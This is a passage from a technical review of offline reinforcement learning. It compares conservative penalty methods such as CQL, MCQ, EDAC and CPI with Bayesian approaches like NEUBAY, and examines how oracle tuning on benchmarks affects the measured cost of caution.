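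Separating these effects requires training with the same range of penalties, including none, at every data size. Some runs would also need more samples from an unchanged policy and others more varied data, and both sets would need repeating with larger networks. Five penalties, four data sizes, two kinds of data and two network sizes make 80 combinations, or 320 training runs with four random seeds each. Park and colleagues give three days as the upper limit for a run on a single graphics processor, so one task could take 960 processor-days. This amount of computation may help explain why, as Ma and colleagues report, very few studies of deep reinforcement learning have analysed scaling systematically.

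## Algorithms built to be less conservative

A fixed penalty can reduce return by pushing an untried action's value lower than safety requires, or by keeping the policy close to bad actions that are common in the data. Several algorithms published since 2021 each relax one part of the conservatism, so they can help test how much that part reduces return. But they usually change something else too, such as the number of critics or the amount of tuning. The published ablations, which remove one component at a time, only sometimes separate the causes.

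### Milder values for unsupported actions

In the earlier three-action example, the dataset contains actions worth 10 and 8, and the network wrongly estimates the value of an unseen third action as 15. The dataset has no reward for the third action that would raise its estimate again, so CQL's penalty keeps lowering it, though more and more slowly. Because a network gives similar outputs for similar actions, this can also lower the values of recorded actions near the edge of the data.

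Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, stop the push at a definite level. Their algorithm, MCQ, gives every unsupported action a pseudo-value just below that of the best supported one:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\max_{a'\in\mathrm{Support}(\pi_\beta(\cdot|s))}Q(s,a')-\delta,\qquad\delta>0.$$

With a tiny $\delta$, the third action gets a value just under 10. That is far above its true value of 2, but the overestimate does no harm because the maximum at that state is still 10, so the backup gives the correct target of 10.9.

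If the third action were really worth 15, MCQ would still value it just under 10 and never choose it. In its exact form, the method therefore cannot recover return lost by avoiding good unseen actions, only return that a heavier penalty loses by distorting the values of recorded actions. The guarantee has the same limit, because Lyu and colleagues prove that the learned values lie between those of the behaviour policy and those of the best policy the data supports.

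On a robot, nobody knows exactly which actions the data supports. MCQ trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions, draws $N$ actions from it and uses the highest Q-value among them as the pseudo-value $y'$. The critic then minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[(Q(s,a)-y')^2\big],$$

where $y$ is the ordinary backup target. A smaller $N$ makes the method more conservative. If the two recorded actions are equally common, the pseudo-value averages 9 with one sample, 9.5 with two and almost 10 with ten.

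The second term also applies to recorded actions whenever the policy chooses them. Suppose the policy takes the action worth 8 as often as the data does, and $\lambda=0.7$. The action's estimated value settles at $0.7\times8+0.3\times10=8.6$, which shrinks the gap between it and the better action from 2 to 1.4. This distortion is milder than CQL's because it fades as the policy stops choosing that action.

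Lyu and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the pseudo-value can exceed the best supported value. If the generative model's distribution differs from the behaviour policy's by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation, the excess is at most $(1-(1-2\epsilon)^N)\,r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\epsilon=0.01$, $N=10$ samples, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is about 18, and true values cannot exceed 100. They call this result "no erroneous overestimation", which seems too strong for a limit of that size.

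Lyu and colleagues reported in 2022 that Mildly Conservative Q-learning (MCQ) beat recent methods on most of D4RL's walking and running datasets, especially the non-expert ones, where a milder penalty should help most. They also argue that conservatism should be as mild as possible to help generalisation, although Weltevrede and colleagues found that in new situations a mild but uneven penalty can do worse than a heavy, symmetric one.

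*Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao and colleagues, 2024) goes a little further and lets the backup use unrecorded actions that are close to recorded ones. It takes a weighted average of the best value among these nearby actions and the best value among recorded actions. If the best recorded action is worth 10 and a nearby action has an estimated value of 12 with a weight of 0.25, the backup uses 10.5. This captures only a quarter of the possible gain if the estimate of 12 is correct, but it also passes on only a quarter of the error if the estimate is too high.

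### Penalising only some unsupported actions

*Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024) also bases its penalty on distance. Neural networks interpolate between training examples better than they extrapolate beyond them, so the algorithm lowers Q-values only for actions far from the dataset and keeps the network's estimates for actions within or near it. Suppose the recorded actions in some state are 0.2 and 0.4. The algorithm penalizes an action of 0.9 but not an action of 0.3, even though neither is in the data. If the value peaks at 0.3, the policy can choose a better action than any in the data, which the exact form of MCQ rules out.

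The approach depends on values changing smoothly between recorded actions. This assumption can fail when, for example, the recorded actions include steering a car both left and right around an obstacle. Both actions are good, but their average would steer the car into the obstacle.

EDAC, which An and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures uncertainty instead of distance. It extends a simpler method, SAC-N, which trains $N$ critics and uses the lowest of their estimates in each backup. If the critics' estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\bar Q$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest averages

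$$\bar Q-c(N)\,\sigma,$$

where $c$ is 0.56 for two critics, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. The number of critics is therefore a penalty strength.

Suppose ten critics' estimates for a recorded action average 10 with a spread of 0.2, giving a penalised value of about 9.7. An unseen action with an average of 15 and a spread of 5 has a penalised value of 7.3, so the policy avoids it. If the spread is only 2, the penalised value is 11.9 and the policy picks the unseen action. CQL could have suppressed that action regardless of how close the estimates were.

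The weak point is that critics can agree and all be wrong. They train on the same data, so near that data their values often rise in the same direction. When they do, the lowest estimate rises too and gives little protection. EDAC adds a loss proportional to

$$\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(\nabla_aQ_i(s,a),\nabla_aQ_j(s,a)\big),$$

which is large when two critics' values increase most steeply in the same direction. Minimising it spreads the critics' opinions about actions just outside the data, so fewer critics can provide the same protection.

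In the published scores that Hu and colleagues compiled in 2023, EDAC beat CQL by an average of 9.4 points on random data, 23.9 on medium data and 6.3 on expert data across the three D4RL robots. This fits the idea that CQL loses the least performance where imitation already works. But EDAC also trains many more critics than CQL, and averaging out their errors could raise returns by itself. An ensemble alone is not enough, though, since SAC-N also uses one and gets only 40.8 on Hopper's medium dataset, compared with 101.7 for EDAC, in the scores Upadhyay (2026) compiled in *UNIQ*.

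EDAC fails almost completely on the AntMaze tasks. When Hu and colleagues ran its published code with ten critics, its scores over six mazes totalled 16.7, compared with 303.6 for CQL and 163.8 for TD3+BC. EDAC's uncertainty penalty may have outweighed the reward, since rewards are rare in these mazes and even a small uncertainty penalty ruined NEUBAY's results there. Nobody in these comparisons tested this by varying EDAC's penalty on the mazes.

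### Penalties that vary from state to state

A single penalty strength has to work for both states recorded thousands of times and states recorded only once. *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Joey Hong, Aviral Kumar and Sergey Levine (2022), postpones the choice of how conservative to be until the policy is in use. The Q-function takes a confidence level as an extra input and estimates a lower bound on the true value that should hold with that confidence. A single network therefore provides a range of policies, from more to less conservative.

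The earlier two-arm bandit, where arm A has far more samples but arm B has the higher average, shows the benefit of adjusting the confidence level during deployment. With intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, an agent that requires 73% confidence picks A, and one that requires 40% picks B. An agent can start at the lower level and become more cautious if B's rewards are low. This requires feedback, which a hospital might get too slowly to use.

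Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, set the strength during training. A small network outputs a penalty weight $\beta(s)$ for each state. In their version of TD3+BC, it learns by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\big(n^2\delta^2-(a-\pi(s))^2\big)\,\beta(s)\Big],$$

where $\delta=0.1$ is the size of the noise that TD3 normally adds when exploring. At $n=2$, the policy may differ from the recorded action by 0.2. If it is closer than that, the bracket is positive and the weight falls, which lets the critic have more influence. If it is further away, the weight rises, up to 1.5 times the baseline's original setting. Training starts with a small $n$ and increases it gradually. The CQL version works in the same way but uses the probability of the recorded action instead of its distance.

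One problem with this rule is that it makes the penalty strongest where the recorded actions vary most. If half the recorded actions in a state are 0.5 and half are −0.5, no policy can be within 0.2 of both, so the weight rises to its maximum. Luo and colleagues noticed that the rule also makes the policy imitate bad recorded actions along with good ones, so they apply the constraint only to selected data. On most datasets they select episodes with high returns. On medium-replay data they first train IQL and keep the actions it rates above average for their state.

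The table gives their scores, averaged over the three robots. They tested no random data.

| Data | CQL | Adaptive CQL | TD3+BC | Adaptive TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 72.4 | 83.3 | 64.1 | 81.6 |
| Medium | 64.8 | 79.3 | 63.1 | 82.0 |
| Medium-expert | 100.0 | 108.0 | 101.5 | 103.7 |
| Expert | 105.3 | 109.2 | 104.8 | 105.0 |

Both algorithms gain a lot on the weaker data, but on expert data TD3+BC gains almost nothing and CQL gains about 4 points. The overall improvements are larger than the variation between runs would explain, but they are concentrated on one robot. Hopper's medium and medium-replay datasets account for about two thirds of TD3+BC's total gain. Adding a penalty nearly doubled NEUBAY's score on Hopper medium, so a low score on that dataset does not by itself show that an algorithm is too conservative.

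The adaptive versions also use layer normalisation in their critics, which the baselines' official settings do not include. It rescales the signals inside a network and tends to keep its outputs from growing without limit on unfamiliar inputs. Luo and colleagues added it to prevent catastrophic overestimation. Layer normalisation may have made a weaker penalty safe or improved the results regardless of the penalty.

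ReBRAC, a 2023 descendant of TD3+BC, shows how much layer normalisation and careful tuning can matter. It uses both, and in Upadhyay's compilation it averages 89.7 on nine D4RL datasets, compared with 76.4 for TD3+BC. It constrains both the policy and the value estimates, so it isn't obviously less conservative than TD3+BC.

Luo and colleagues found that the adaptive weight gave better returns than a fixed one on the selected data. This supports varying the penalty between states, but it doesn't show how much of the gap from the original baselines came from layer normalisation.

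Their gains on the mazes are harder to attribute to less conservatism. Adaptive CQL raised the total score over six AntMaze datasets from 294.1 to 406.8, but for these tasks the researchers also added an imitation term, itself a constraint, to CQL's policy objective to keep it stable.

### Calibrating the penalty with held-out data

Upadhyay's UNIQ applies the same idea to IQL. It varies the expectile $\tau$, which sets how close a state's value comes to that of the best recorded action. Several networks estimate each state's value, and the standard deviation of their estimates, $\sigma(s)$, measures how much they disagree. Since a $\sigma(s)$ of 0.5 may be large on one task and small on another, UNIQ divides $\sigma(s)$ by a scale taken from held-out data.

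To get this scale, it sets aside 20% of the transitions and measures how far the value estimates are from satisfying the backup equation on each one. The scale $\hat q$ is the error that 90% of these transitions stay below. The expectile then depends on $u(s)=\sigma(s)/\hat q$:

$$\tau(s)=\tau_{\min}+\frac{\tau_{\max}-\tau_{\min}}{1+e^{5(u(s)-1)}}.$$

With limits of 0.5 and 0.9, $\tau$ is about 0.90 where the networks agree, 0.70 at $u=1$ and 0.50 at $u=2$. UNIQ also applies an ordinary uncertainty penalty by subtracting $\kappa\sigma(s')$ from the value of the next state in each backup.

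The procedure for finding $\hat q$ is called split conformal prediction. If new transitions resemble the held-out ones, it guarantees that at least 90% of them will have errors no larger than $\hat q$. The guarantee applies to errors in the backup equation, not to the disagreement between networks, so a state with $u>1$ is not necessarily poorly covered. Upadhyay accepts that $\hat q$ only changes the scale and gives no guarantee for individual states.

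UNIQ's reported averages exceed IQL's by 4.4 points on medium data, 4.3 on medium-replay data and 1.9 on medium-expert data, with no results for random or expert data. These gains are small, and the IQL scores come from other publications. On Hopper medium-replay, Upadhyay's table gives IQL 97.4, while Luo and colleagues measured 89.6. That 7.8-point difference is larger than UNIQ's 4.2-point lead there.

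The ablations do not support adaptive conservatism as the cause. They cover four datasets with one training run each.

| Version | Average | Hopper medium-replay |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive $\tau$, $\kappa$ chosen for each dataset | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| One network in place of three | 59.1 | 57.1 |
| Adaptive $\tau$, $\kappa=0$ | 57.7 | 58.1 |
| Adaptive $\tau$, $\kappa=1$ | 48.0 | 13.7 |
| Fixed $\tau$, $\kappa=1$ | 49.1 | 31.5 |
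| No conformal scaling, $\kappa=1$ | 45.2 | 16.1 |

With a single network, there is no disagreement between networks, so $\tau$ stays at its upper limit everywhere and the $\kappa$ penalty is zero. This version scores within 0.3 points of the full method. Upadhyay compares the fixed-$\tau$ result of 49.1 with the full method's 59.4 and attributes the difference to adaptation. But the fixed-$\tau$ run used $\kappa=1$, and at that setting adaptive $\tau$ scores slightly lower, at 48.0.

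The runs are also very noisy. Two versions with the same stated settings ($\kappa=0$, three networks) scored 74.7 and 82.5 on Walker2d medium. All the ablation scores are far below the main results, in which UNIQ averages 77.9 on the same four datasets and scores 101.6 on Hopper medium-replay. One unlucky run can't explain this, because if the 59.3 were one of the three runs behind the 101.6, the other two would have to average about 123. Something else must have differed. It may have been the length of training, since Upadhyay's learning curve for that dataset stays low for the first 700,000 steps.

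The effect of $\kappa$ is large enough to distinguish from this noise. Raising it from 0 to 1 lowered the score on Hopper medium-replay from 58.1 to 13.7. On this evidence, removing a uniform penalty recovered much more return than varying the caution between states.

### Moving the reference policy

All the methods so far leave the behaviour policy as the fixed point from which caution starts. Hu and colleagues, who showed that TD3+BC's results depend heavily on the policy it imitates, built an algorithm that replaces that policy as training improves on it. In conservative policy iteration (CPI), each new policy stays close to the previous one:

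$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t),\qquad\pi_0=\pi_\beta.$$

Here $\tau$ is a penalty strength, unrelated to IQL's expectile. The solution multiplies each action's current probability by $e^{Q/\tau}$ and rescales.

The earlier dataset has 5% expert actions, worth 1, and 95% novice actions, worth 0. With a fixed reference and a penalty strength of 1, the policy takes the expert's action 12.5% of the time, however long it trains. The first CPI update gives the same 12.5%. Each later update uses the previous update's policy as its reference, so the figure rises to 51% after three updates and 89% after five. The penalty is equally strong at every update, but it no longer keeps the policy close to the novice's behavior.

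An action absent from the data keeps a probability of zero, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. Hu and colleagues prove that in a problem with finitely many states and actions, CPI converges to the best policy the data supports. MCQ's exact form also can't do better than that policy.

They tested the idea on gridworlds without neural networks, where the reference policy was the main difference between CPI and ordinary behaviour regularisation. In a 7-by-7 grid, the agent had to travel from the bottom left to the top right, but the agent that generated the data moved up and right 10% of the time each, and down and left 40% each. With a fixed reference, a move up or right becomes the most likely action only if its value exceeds that of a move down or left by more than $\tau\ln4$, or about $1.4\tau$. Behaviour regularisation did badly at large $\tau$, while CPI reached the best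 policy at every $\tau$ tested. Since both methods used the same data, the fixed reference had caused the loss in performance.

For robots, CPI builds on TD3+BC. It pulls the policy towards both the recorded actions and a reference, which is a copy of the policy from two updates earlier. The weight on the reference is $\tau\lambda$ and the weight on the data is essentially $\tau(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is 0.5 or 0.7. The next table compares CPI with the original TD3+BC and two versions with different penalties. "Matched $\alpha$" sets $\alpha=1/\tau$, with the same $\tau$ as CPI on each dataset. "Changing $\alpha$" is the method from *Improving TD3-BC*, which adjusts the weight during training.

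| Data | TD3+BC | Matched $\alpha$ | Changing $\alpha$ | CPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.0 | 18.8 | – | 21.7 |
| Medium-replay | 62.4 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 82.7 |
| Medium | 63.8 | 69.2 | 81.5 | 82.9 |
| Medium-expert | 99.6 | 92.6 | 102.8 | 104.0 |
| Expert | 104.9 | 104.9 | 107.6 | 106.4 |

CPI improves on TD3+BC by 14.7 points on random data, 19.1 on medium data and 1.5 on expert data. On random data, four fifths of the improvement comes from changing $\alpha$ alone, so much of TD3+BC's shortfall there is due to a poorly chosen $\alpha$. CPI used $\tau=0.05$ on the HalfCheetah and Hopper random datasets, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 20, eight times TD3+BC's default.

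Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between matched TD3+BC and CPI to the moving reference. The comparison exaggerates the reference's effect, because matched TD3+BC puts all of $\tau$ on the recorded actions while CPI puts only part of it there. On Hopper medium-expert, matched TD3+BC is more conservative than both CPI and default TD3+BC. Its weight on the data is 1, compared with 0.4 for the default and about 0.3 for CPI, and it scores 76.1, compared with 98.0 for the default and 106.4 for CPI.

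The method with a changing $\alpha$ is a better test because its only reference is the data. On the twelve datasets where both methods have scores, its gain over TD3+BC is 89% of CPI's, so relaxing the penalty at the right time works nearly as well as moving the reference on these robots.

CPI's advantage is much clearer in the mazes. Over six AntMaze datasets, TD3+BC totals 163.8, the matched version 188.0 and CPI 416.0. Success there requires stitching, and a moving reference lets the policy settle on a good continuation over many updates even if it is rare in the data. However, CPI used a higher discount factor and a faster-learning critic on these tasks than on the other robots. Hu and colleagues say only that they matched $\alpha$ for the baseline, so part of the gap could come from those settings.

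CPI also had an advantage over the original TD3+BC because its $\tau$ and $\lambda$ were chosen for each dataset, while TD3+BC used one $\alpha$ throughout. In CPI's experiments, expert data needed a larger $\tau$ than lower-quality, more varied data. A user who knows how the data was collected could apply that rule without trial runs, but would know only whether to use a larger or smaller $\tau$, not what value to choose. The rule also did not hold for Walker2d's random data, where $\tau$ was 2, forty times the value for the other two robots' random data.

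### When a weaker constraint lowered returns

In theory, CPI doesn't need the pull towards recorded actions, because exact updates can never add an unsupported action. Hu and colleagues tried removing it on the robots, starting from a cloned policy, and got poor results. With a neural network, each update takes a few gradient steps towards the new policy instead of computing it exactly, so the policy can drift slightly outside the data. The drifted policy then becomes the reference for the next update, and the drift can accumulate. An action that moves by 0.001 per update in the same direction will move by 1 after 1,000 updates, which is half the range from −1 to 1.

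Keeping only a weak penalty had a similar effect. At $\lambda=0.9$, a tenth of the penalty applies to the recorded actions, and returns rose during training but could later fall to a poor level. At $\lambda=0.1$, the policy learned quickly and then levelled off too low. The higher setting is dangerous for a user without a simulator, who would not see the late decline.

Luo and colleagues found another failure when they applied the constraint only to high-return episodes in medium-replay data. This approach works on uniform datasets, where high-return episodes visit most of the same states as the others. But a replay dataset also contains many states visited only in low-return episodes, and the policy was unconstrained there. The critic still trained on those states, so overestimated values could spread from them to the rest. Returns fell sharply and became unstable. Selecting the better actions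 within each state avoided the problem, because every state kept at least one recorded action to constrain the policy.

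## Methods that drop explicit conservatism

Every algorithm in the previous section keeps a penalty or constraint that discourages actions outside the data. Bayesian offline RL instead keeps a probability distribution over the environments that could have produced the dataset, and trains the policy to maximise average return across them. Once deployed, the policy adapts as its observations show which of these environments it is probably in.

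The Bayesian average over possible environments differs from running an online algorithm without a penalty, as Yarats and colleagues did with TD3 on exploratory data. TD3 learns one set of values, so it favors an unseen action that happens to get a high estimate. The Bayesian average includes both the environments where that action is good and those where it is bad.

### Limited data as a hidden fact

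The theory comes from Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*. Bayes' rule combines a prior over environments $\mathcal M$ with the dataset to give a posterior $P(\mathcal M\mid\mathcal D)$. The policy then maximises

$$J_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\mathcal M\sim P(\mathcal M\mid\mathcal D)}\big[J_{\mathcal M}(\pi)\big].$$

The agent acts in one of these environments but doesn't know which. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent can't observe everything that affects its results. Here it can't observe the rules of the environment and can infer them only from what follows its actions. The best policy therefore generally depends on the history of the episode, although the current state would be enough in a known environment.

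One of their examples is a driver whose data covers the main roads well but barely covers a side street. Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes. The side street takes 15 if it is clear. If it is blocked, the driver finds out after 5 minutes, drives back in another 5 and takes the main road, for a total of 40. If both cases are equally likely, trying the side street averages 27.5 minutes, but a conservative policy takes the main road. A policy without memory can't use the side street safely, because when it returns to the junction, it is in the same state as before and turns into the side street again.

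Ghosh and colleagues prove that the loss from having no memory can be very large. In their example, the agent starts in the middle of a corridor with an exit at one end, $n$ steps away, and can't tell from the data which end it is. Each step gives a reward of −1. An agent with memory walks to one end and, if it finds no exit, walks back to the other, for an average return of $-2n$. No memoryless policy can do better than $-n^2/2$. With $n=100$, the agent with memory averages −200 and a memoryless policy averages −5,000 at best. A policy that picks a direction at random on every step averages about −30,000. Adjusting a penalty wouldn't help, because the policy would still have no memory.

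### A first algorithm with memory

The APE-V algorithm trains several Q-networks, each representing one possible environment. The networks have equal weights at the start of an episode. After each step, APE-V multiplies a network's weight by $e^{-\delta^2}$, where $\delta$ is the gap between its Q-value and the observed reward plus its discounted value for the next state, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If two networks have gaps of 0 and 1 at each step, their weights become 73% and 27% after one step and 88% and 12% after two. The policy takes the weights as an input and maximises the weighted average of the Q-values.

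The clearest test was a room with four doors, only one of them unlocked. A photograph indicated which door, but the agent had too few training photographs to classify every new one correctly. APE-V had the highest success rate, and it often succeeded when only one of its five networks classified the photograph correctly. A conservative policy, which subtracted a multiple of the networks' spread from their mean, did worse than a single network. It sometimes stood still without trying any door. The networks gave very different values for moving right but similar values for standing still, so the penalty made standing still the best option.

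Results elsewhere were weaker. After training on 200 mazes, APE-V solved 31% of new ones and a conservative version solved 23%. With 1,000 training mazes, the rates were 79% and 75%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. On five of D4RL's medium and medium-replay datasets, APE-V scored between 3.3 points below and 4.2 points above SAC-N. Ghosh and colleagues think these datasets rarely leave several distinct strategies to choose between. The D4RL version also trained its Q-functions with SAC-N, so it kept SAC-N's conservatism and its scores can't be used to measure the effect of removing it.

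### How NEUBAY works

NEUBAY, the algorithm from the earlier penalty sweep, follows the Bayesian objective more closely. Ni and colleagues train it as follows:

1. Train 100 world models on the dataset, each predicting the next state and reward, and treat them as 100 equally likely environments.
2. Pick a random point in a recorded episode, choose one model at random, and let the policy act inside that model from there on.
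3. End the rollout when the models' predictions for a step differ more than they do for any step in the dataset, or when the episode is over.
4. Train the policy and critic on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps, then repeat from step 2.

The policy and critic are recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the episode so far, for up to 1,000 steps.

This memory is useful because the same model is kept for the whole rollout. Suppose half the models predict that an unseen action always gives a reward of 1 and the other half predict that it always gives 0. With a fixed model, the policy can try the action once and learn what reward it will give for the rest of the rollout. Earlier methods such as MBPO draw a new model at every step. Each reward would then be 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the earlier rewards were, and the policy would learn that past rewards don't help predict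 future ones.

Long rollouts also need models whose errors don't explode. On HalfCheetah medium-expert data, the predicted states of an ordinary model diverged after about 10 steps. Ni and colleagues add layer normalisation to the models, which caps how much the predicted state can change in one step. The total change then grows at most linearly with the number of steps, which limits the error, though the predictions can still be inaccurate.

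### Why long rollouts reduce overestimation

As explained earlier, a longer rollout gives less weight to the estimated value of its last state. Training may never update that value directly, so nothing corrects an overestimate there. Ni and colleagues adapt an earlier bound on how far this error reaches. After $H$ steps, the error in the first state's value is at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\delta_j+\gamma^H\epsilon,$$

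where the $\delta_j$ are the small errors in fitting each backup and $\epsilon$ is the error at the last state. Suppose every $\delta_j$ is 0.1, $\epsilon$ is 50 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. With 10 steps the limit is about 46, nearly all of it from the last state. With 256 steps it is about 13, of which the last state contributes less than 4.

The formula measures error relative to the learned model, so it leaves out the model's own mistakes, which accumulate as the rollout gets longer. The cut-off in step 3 is meant to control those mistakes.

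Ni and colleagues tested stricter cut-offs, which end a rollout once a step's uncertainty exceeds a chosen percentile of the uncertainty across recorded steps. If simulated steps were about as uncertain as recorded ones, rollouts would last 10 steps on average with a 90th-percentile cut-off and 100 steps with a 99th-percentile cut-off.

| Share of recorded steps below the cut-off | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion |
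|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 99.9% | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| 99% | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| 90% | 22.5 | 16.7 |

Trusting the models less made the results much worse, because the critic's estimates then rose far above the returns the policy earned. At the 100% setting, on 21 of the 23 tasks with thousand-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task. Most model-based methods stop rollouts after 20 steps or fewer.

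### The caution that remains

Ni and colleagues define explicit conservatism as deliberately adding pessimism to policy learning. Their definition excludes standard online RL remedies for overestimation, and NEUBAY has no explicit conservatism under it. When NEUBAY cuts off a rollout, it applies no penalty, and the backup still uses the critic's ordinary estimate for the last state. MOReL, an earlier method that also ran long rollouts, sent the agent to a terminal state with a large negative reward whenever its models' predictions differed too much.

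The cut-off still limits how much the policy can learn from the models outside the data. In the two-armed bandit, where an agent without a penalty learned to try the unseen arm, Ni and colleagues let every rollout run for the full 100 pulls. The unseen arm was so much more uncertain than the recorded one that NEUBAY's cut-off would have ended the rollout at its first pull. The agent would then have had no simulated experience of what to do next, and the critic would have had to extrapolate. The full algorithm therefore can't reproduce the exploration that worked so well in the bandit, at least for actions this unfamiliar.

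Memory also matters less on the robots than the theory suggests. A memoryless version of NEUBAY averaged 75.8 on D4RL locomotion, compared with 80.1 for the full version, and scored slightly higher than the full version on NeoRL (66.8 against 64.7). Most of the return on these tasks evidently doesn't depend on adapting during the episode. On the four AntMaze datasets where NEUBAY scored above zero, removing memory cut the average from 43.2 to 1.3. However, the goal's exact position in AntMaze varies between episodes and the agent can't observe it, so memory may help for reasons unrelated to gaps in the data.

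Long rollouts don't require dropping the uncertainty penalty, either. Ni and colleagues describe a concurrent method, ADM-v2, that uses the penalty, simulates whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and gets strong results. In tests of ADM-v2, long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong, and very long ones could lower returns when it was weak.

### Benchmark results

NEUBAY's averages are below those of the best conservative methods on all four benchmarks. The comparisons for Adroit and AntMaze include only model-based methods. MoMo and LEQ, like VIPO, are conservative methods that plan with learned models.

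| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

NEUBAY's entire gap to VIPO on D4RL locomotion comes from Hopper medium, where NEUBAY scored 54.2 and VIPO 107.7. Over the other eleven datasets, NEUBAY averaged 82.5 and VIPO 81.4. Adding a penalty to NEUBAY closed nearly all of the Hopper gap in the earlier sweep, so conservatism helped a great deal there. On AntMaze, however, penalties made NEUBAY worse. Ni and colleagues attribute the AntMaze gap to narrow data, rare rewards and a robot whose contacts with the ground are hard to model.

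NEUBAY had the highest published mean on 7 of the 33 datasets, with a statistically significant lead on 3 of those 7. To find out where the approach works, Ni and colleagues sorted the datasets by quality and coverage and counted how often NEUBAY was among the best methods.

| Data | Examples | Among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | D4RL random, NeoRL low, Adroit door and hammer | 5 of 11 |
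| Medium quality, moderate coverage | D4RL medium-replay and medium-expert | 5 of 7 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | D4RL medium, NeoRL medium and high, most of AntMaze | 3 of 15 |

Judging by the bandit, dropping the penalty should help most on low-quality data, where good actions are missing. The counts support this only partly, since NEUBAY's best record is on medium-quality data with moderate coverage. The low-quality results are also hard to interpret because they include four door and hammer datasets on which most methods achieve almost nothing, and NEUBAY scored about zero on three of them. Ni and colleagues put five AntMaze datasets in the narrow group but acknowledge that they could also count as low-quality. Counting them that way would probably worsen NEUBAY's record on low-quality data.

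The weak results on narrow data are easier to explain. If every recorded step is similar, the cut-off is low, so a small departure from the data ends the rollout. The data also give the ensemble little evidence about different steps, as with the bandit's unseen arm.

### Offline policies as a starting point

Some of the same researchers have since generalized the idea. In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that when a policy will keep learning after deployment, offline training should prepare it to learn. They call such a policy an adaptive prior and say that it needs memory, exploration and self-correction. It can adapt by using the episode's history, planning ahead with a model, or updating the network's parameters, temporarily or permanently.

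Their main objection to conservatism is that it continues to hurt performance after offline training. If a method gives a good action almost no probability, say one in a million, the policy will take it on average once in a million visits to the state, so further training will rarely have a chance to reward it. Conditions may also change after the data is recorded, so that the best recorded action is no longer the best one.

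Scoring a single episode doesn't capture these benefits. The position paper proposes adding up returns over several episodes, with memory carried from one to the next. If the driver makes only one trip, trying the side street is worthwhile only if the chance that it is clear exceeds 40%. If the driver makes the same trip 100 times and the street is either always clear or always blocked, trying it once is worthwhile when that chance is above about 0.7%.

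Ni and colleagues acknowledge that research on this kind of adaptability has mostly used bandit-like problems and illustrative changes to existing tasks, and that few benchmarks test whether an offline policy improves with use. NEUBAY's small gains from memory on the walking-robot tests are weak evidence for or against such adaptability, because those tests use the environment that produced the data and don't carry memory between episodes.

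### When a trial is expensive

The argument for exploration assumes that mistakes do little harm. If the driver can't turn around in the side street and a blocked street makes the trip take 90 minutes, a single trial is worthwhile only when the chance of a clear street is above 80%.

A Bayesian policy takes this into account without any penalty, provided that the reward reflects the delay and the probabilities are about right. Either condition can fail. If the models estimate a 90% chance that the street is clear, the expected trip time is 22.5 minutes, so the policy chooses that street. If the real chance is 50%, the trip averages 52.5 minutes, against 30 on the main road. The data contains too few trips down that street to reveal this mistake in advance. A conservative policy would have stayed on the main road whatever the models predicted.

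Maximizing average return may also be the wrong aim when a mistake is irreversible. In a hospital, a trial that harms one patient but improves treatment for the next hundred can raise the average return, even though the harmed patient does not benefit.

Neither paper recommends dropping caution in such cases. Ni and colleagues advise using NEUBAY where the policy can adapt during deployment and restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical. The position paper accepts that some conservatism may still be necessary and notes that users can adjust its strength at deployment.

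## How benchmarks and scoring affect the measured cost

Most of the researchers whose scores appear above could run candidate policies in the simulator and report the best score. This and other testing choices affect the size of the measured cost, and sometimes its sign.

### Choosing the penalty by testing it

Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by the final policy's return in the true environment. They disclose this oracle tuning and describe it as common practice, including for the methods they compare with NEUBAY.

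In the penalty sweep, the average score across D4RL datasets was 80.1 without a penalty and 86.8 with the best penalty for each dataset. The option of a penalty therefore seems to add 6.7 points, though part of that gain is luck in the selection. With the same trained policies, picking one of the five strengths (including zero) at random gives an expected average of 74.2, so the option seems to lower the average by 5.9 points.

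Tuning also gives each dataset its own degree of caution. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tried CQL with $\alpha$ at 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. They chose 0.1 on random data for all three robots, and 10 or 100 on expert data. For HalfCheetah they chose 0.1 on medium data and 100 on medium-expert data. CQL's average score therefore combines very different degrees of caution, each chosen for its dataset using information that an offline user lacks.

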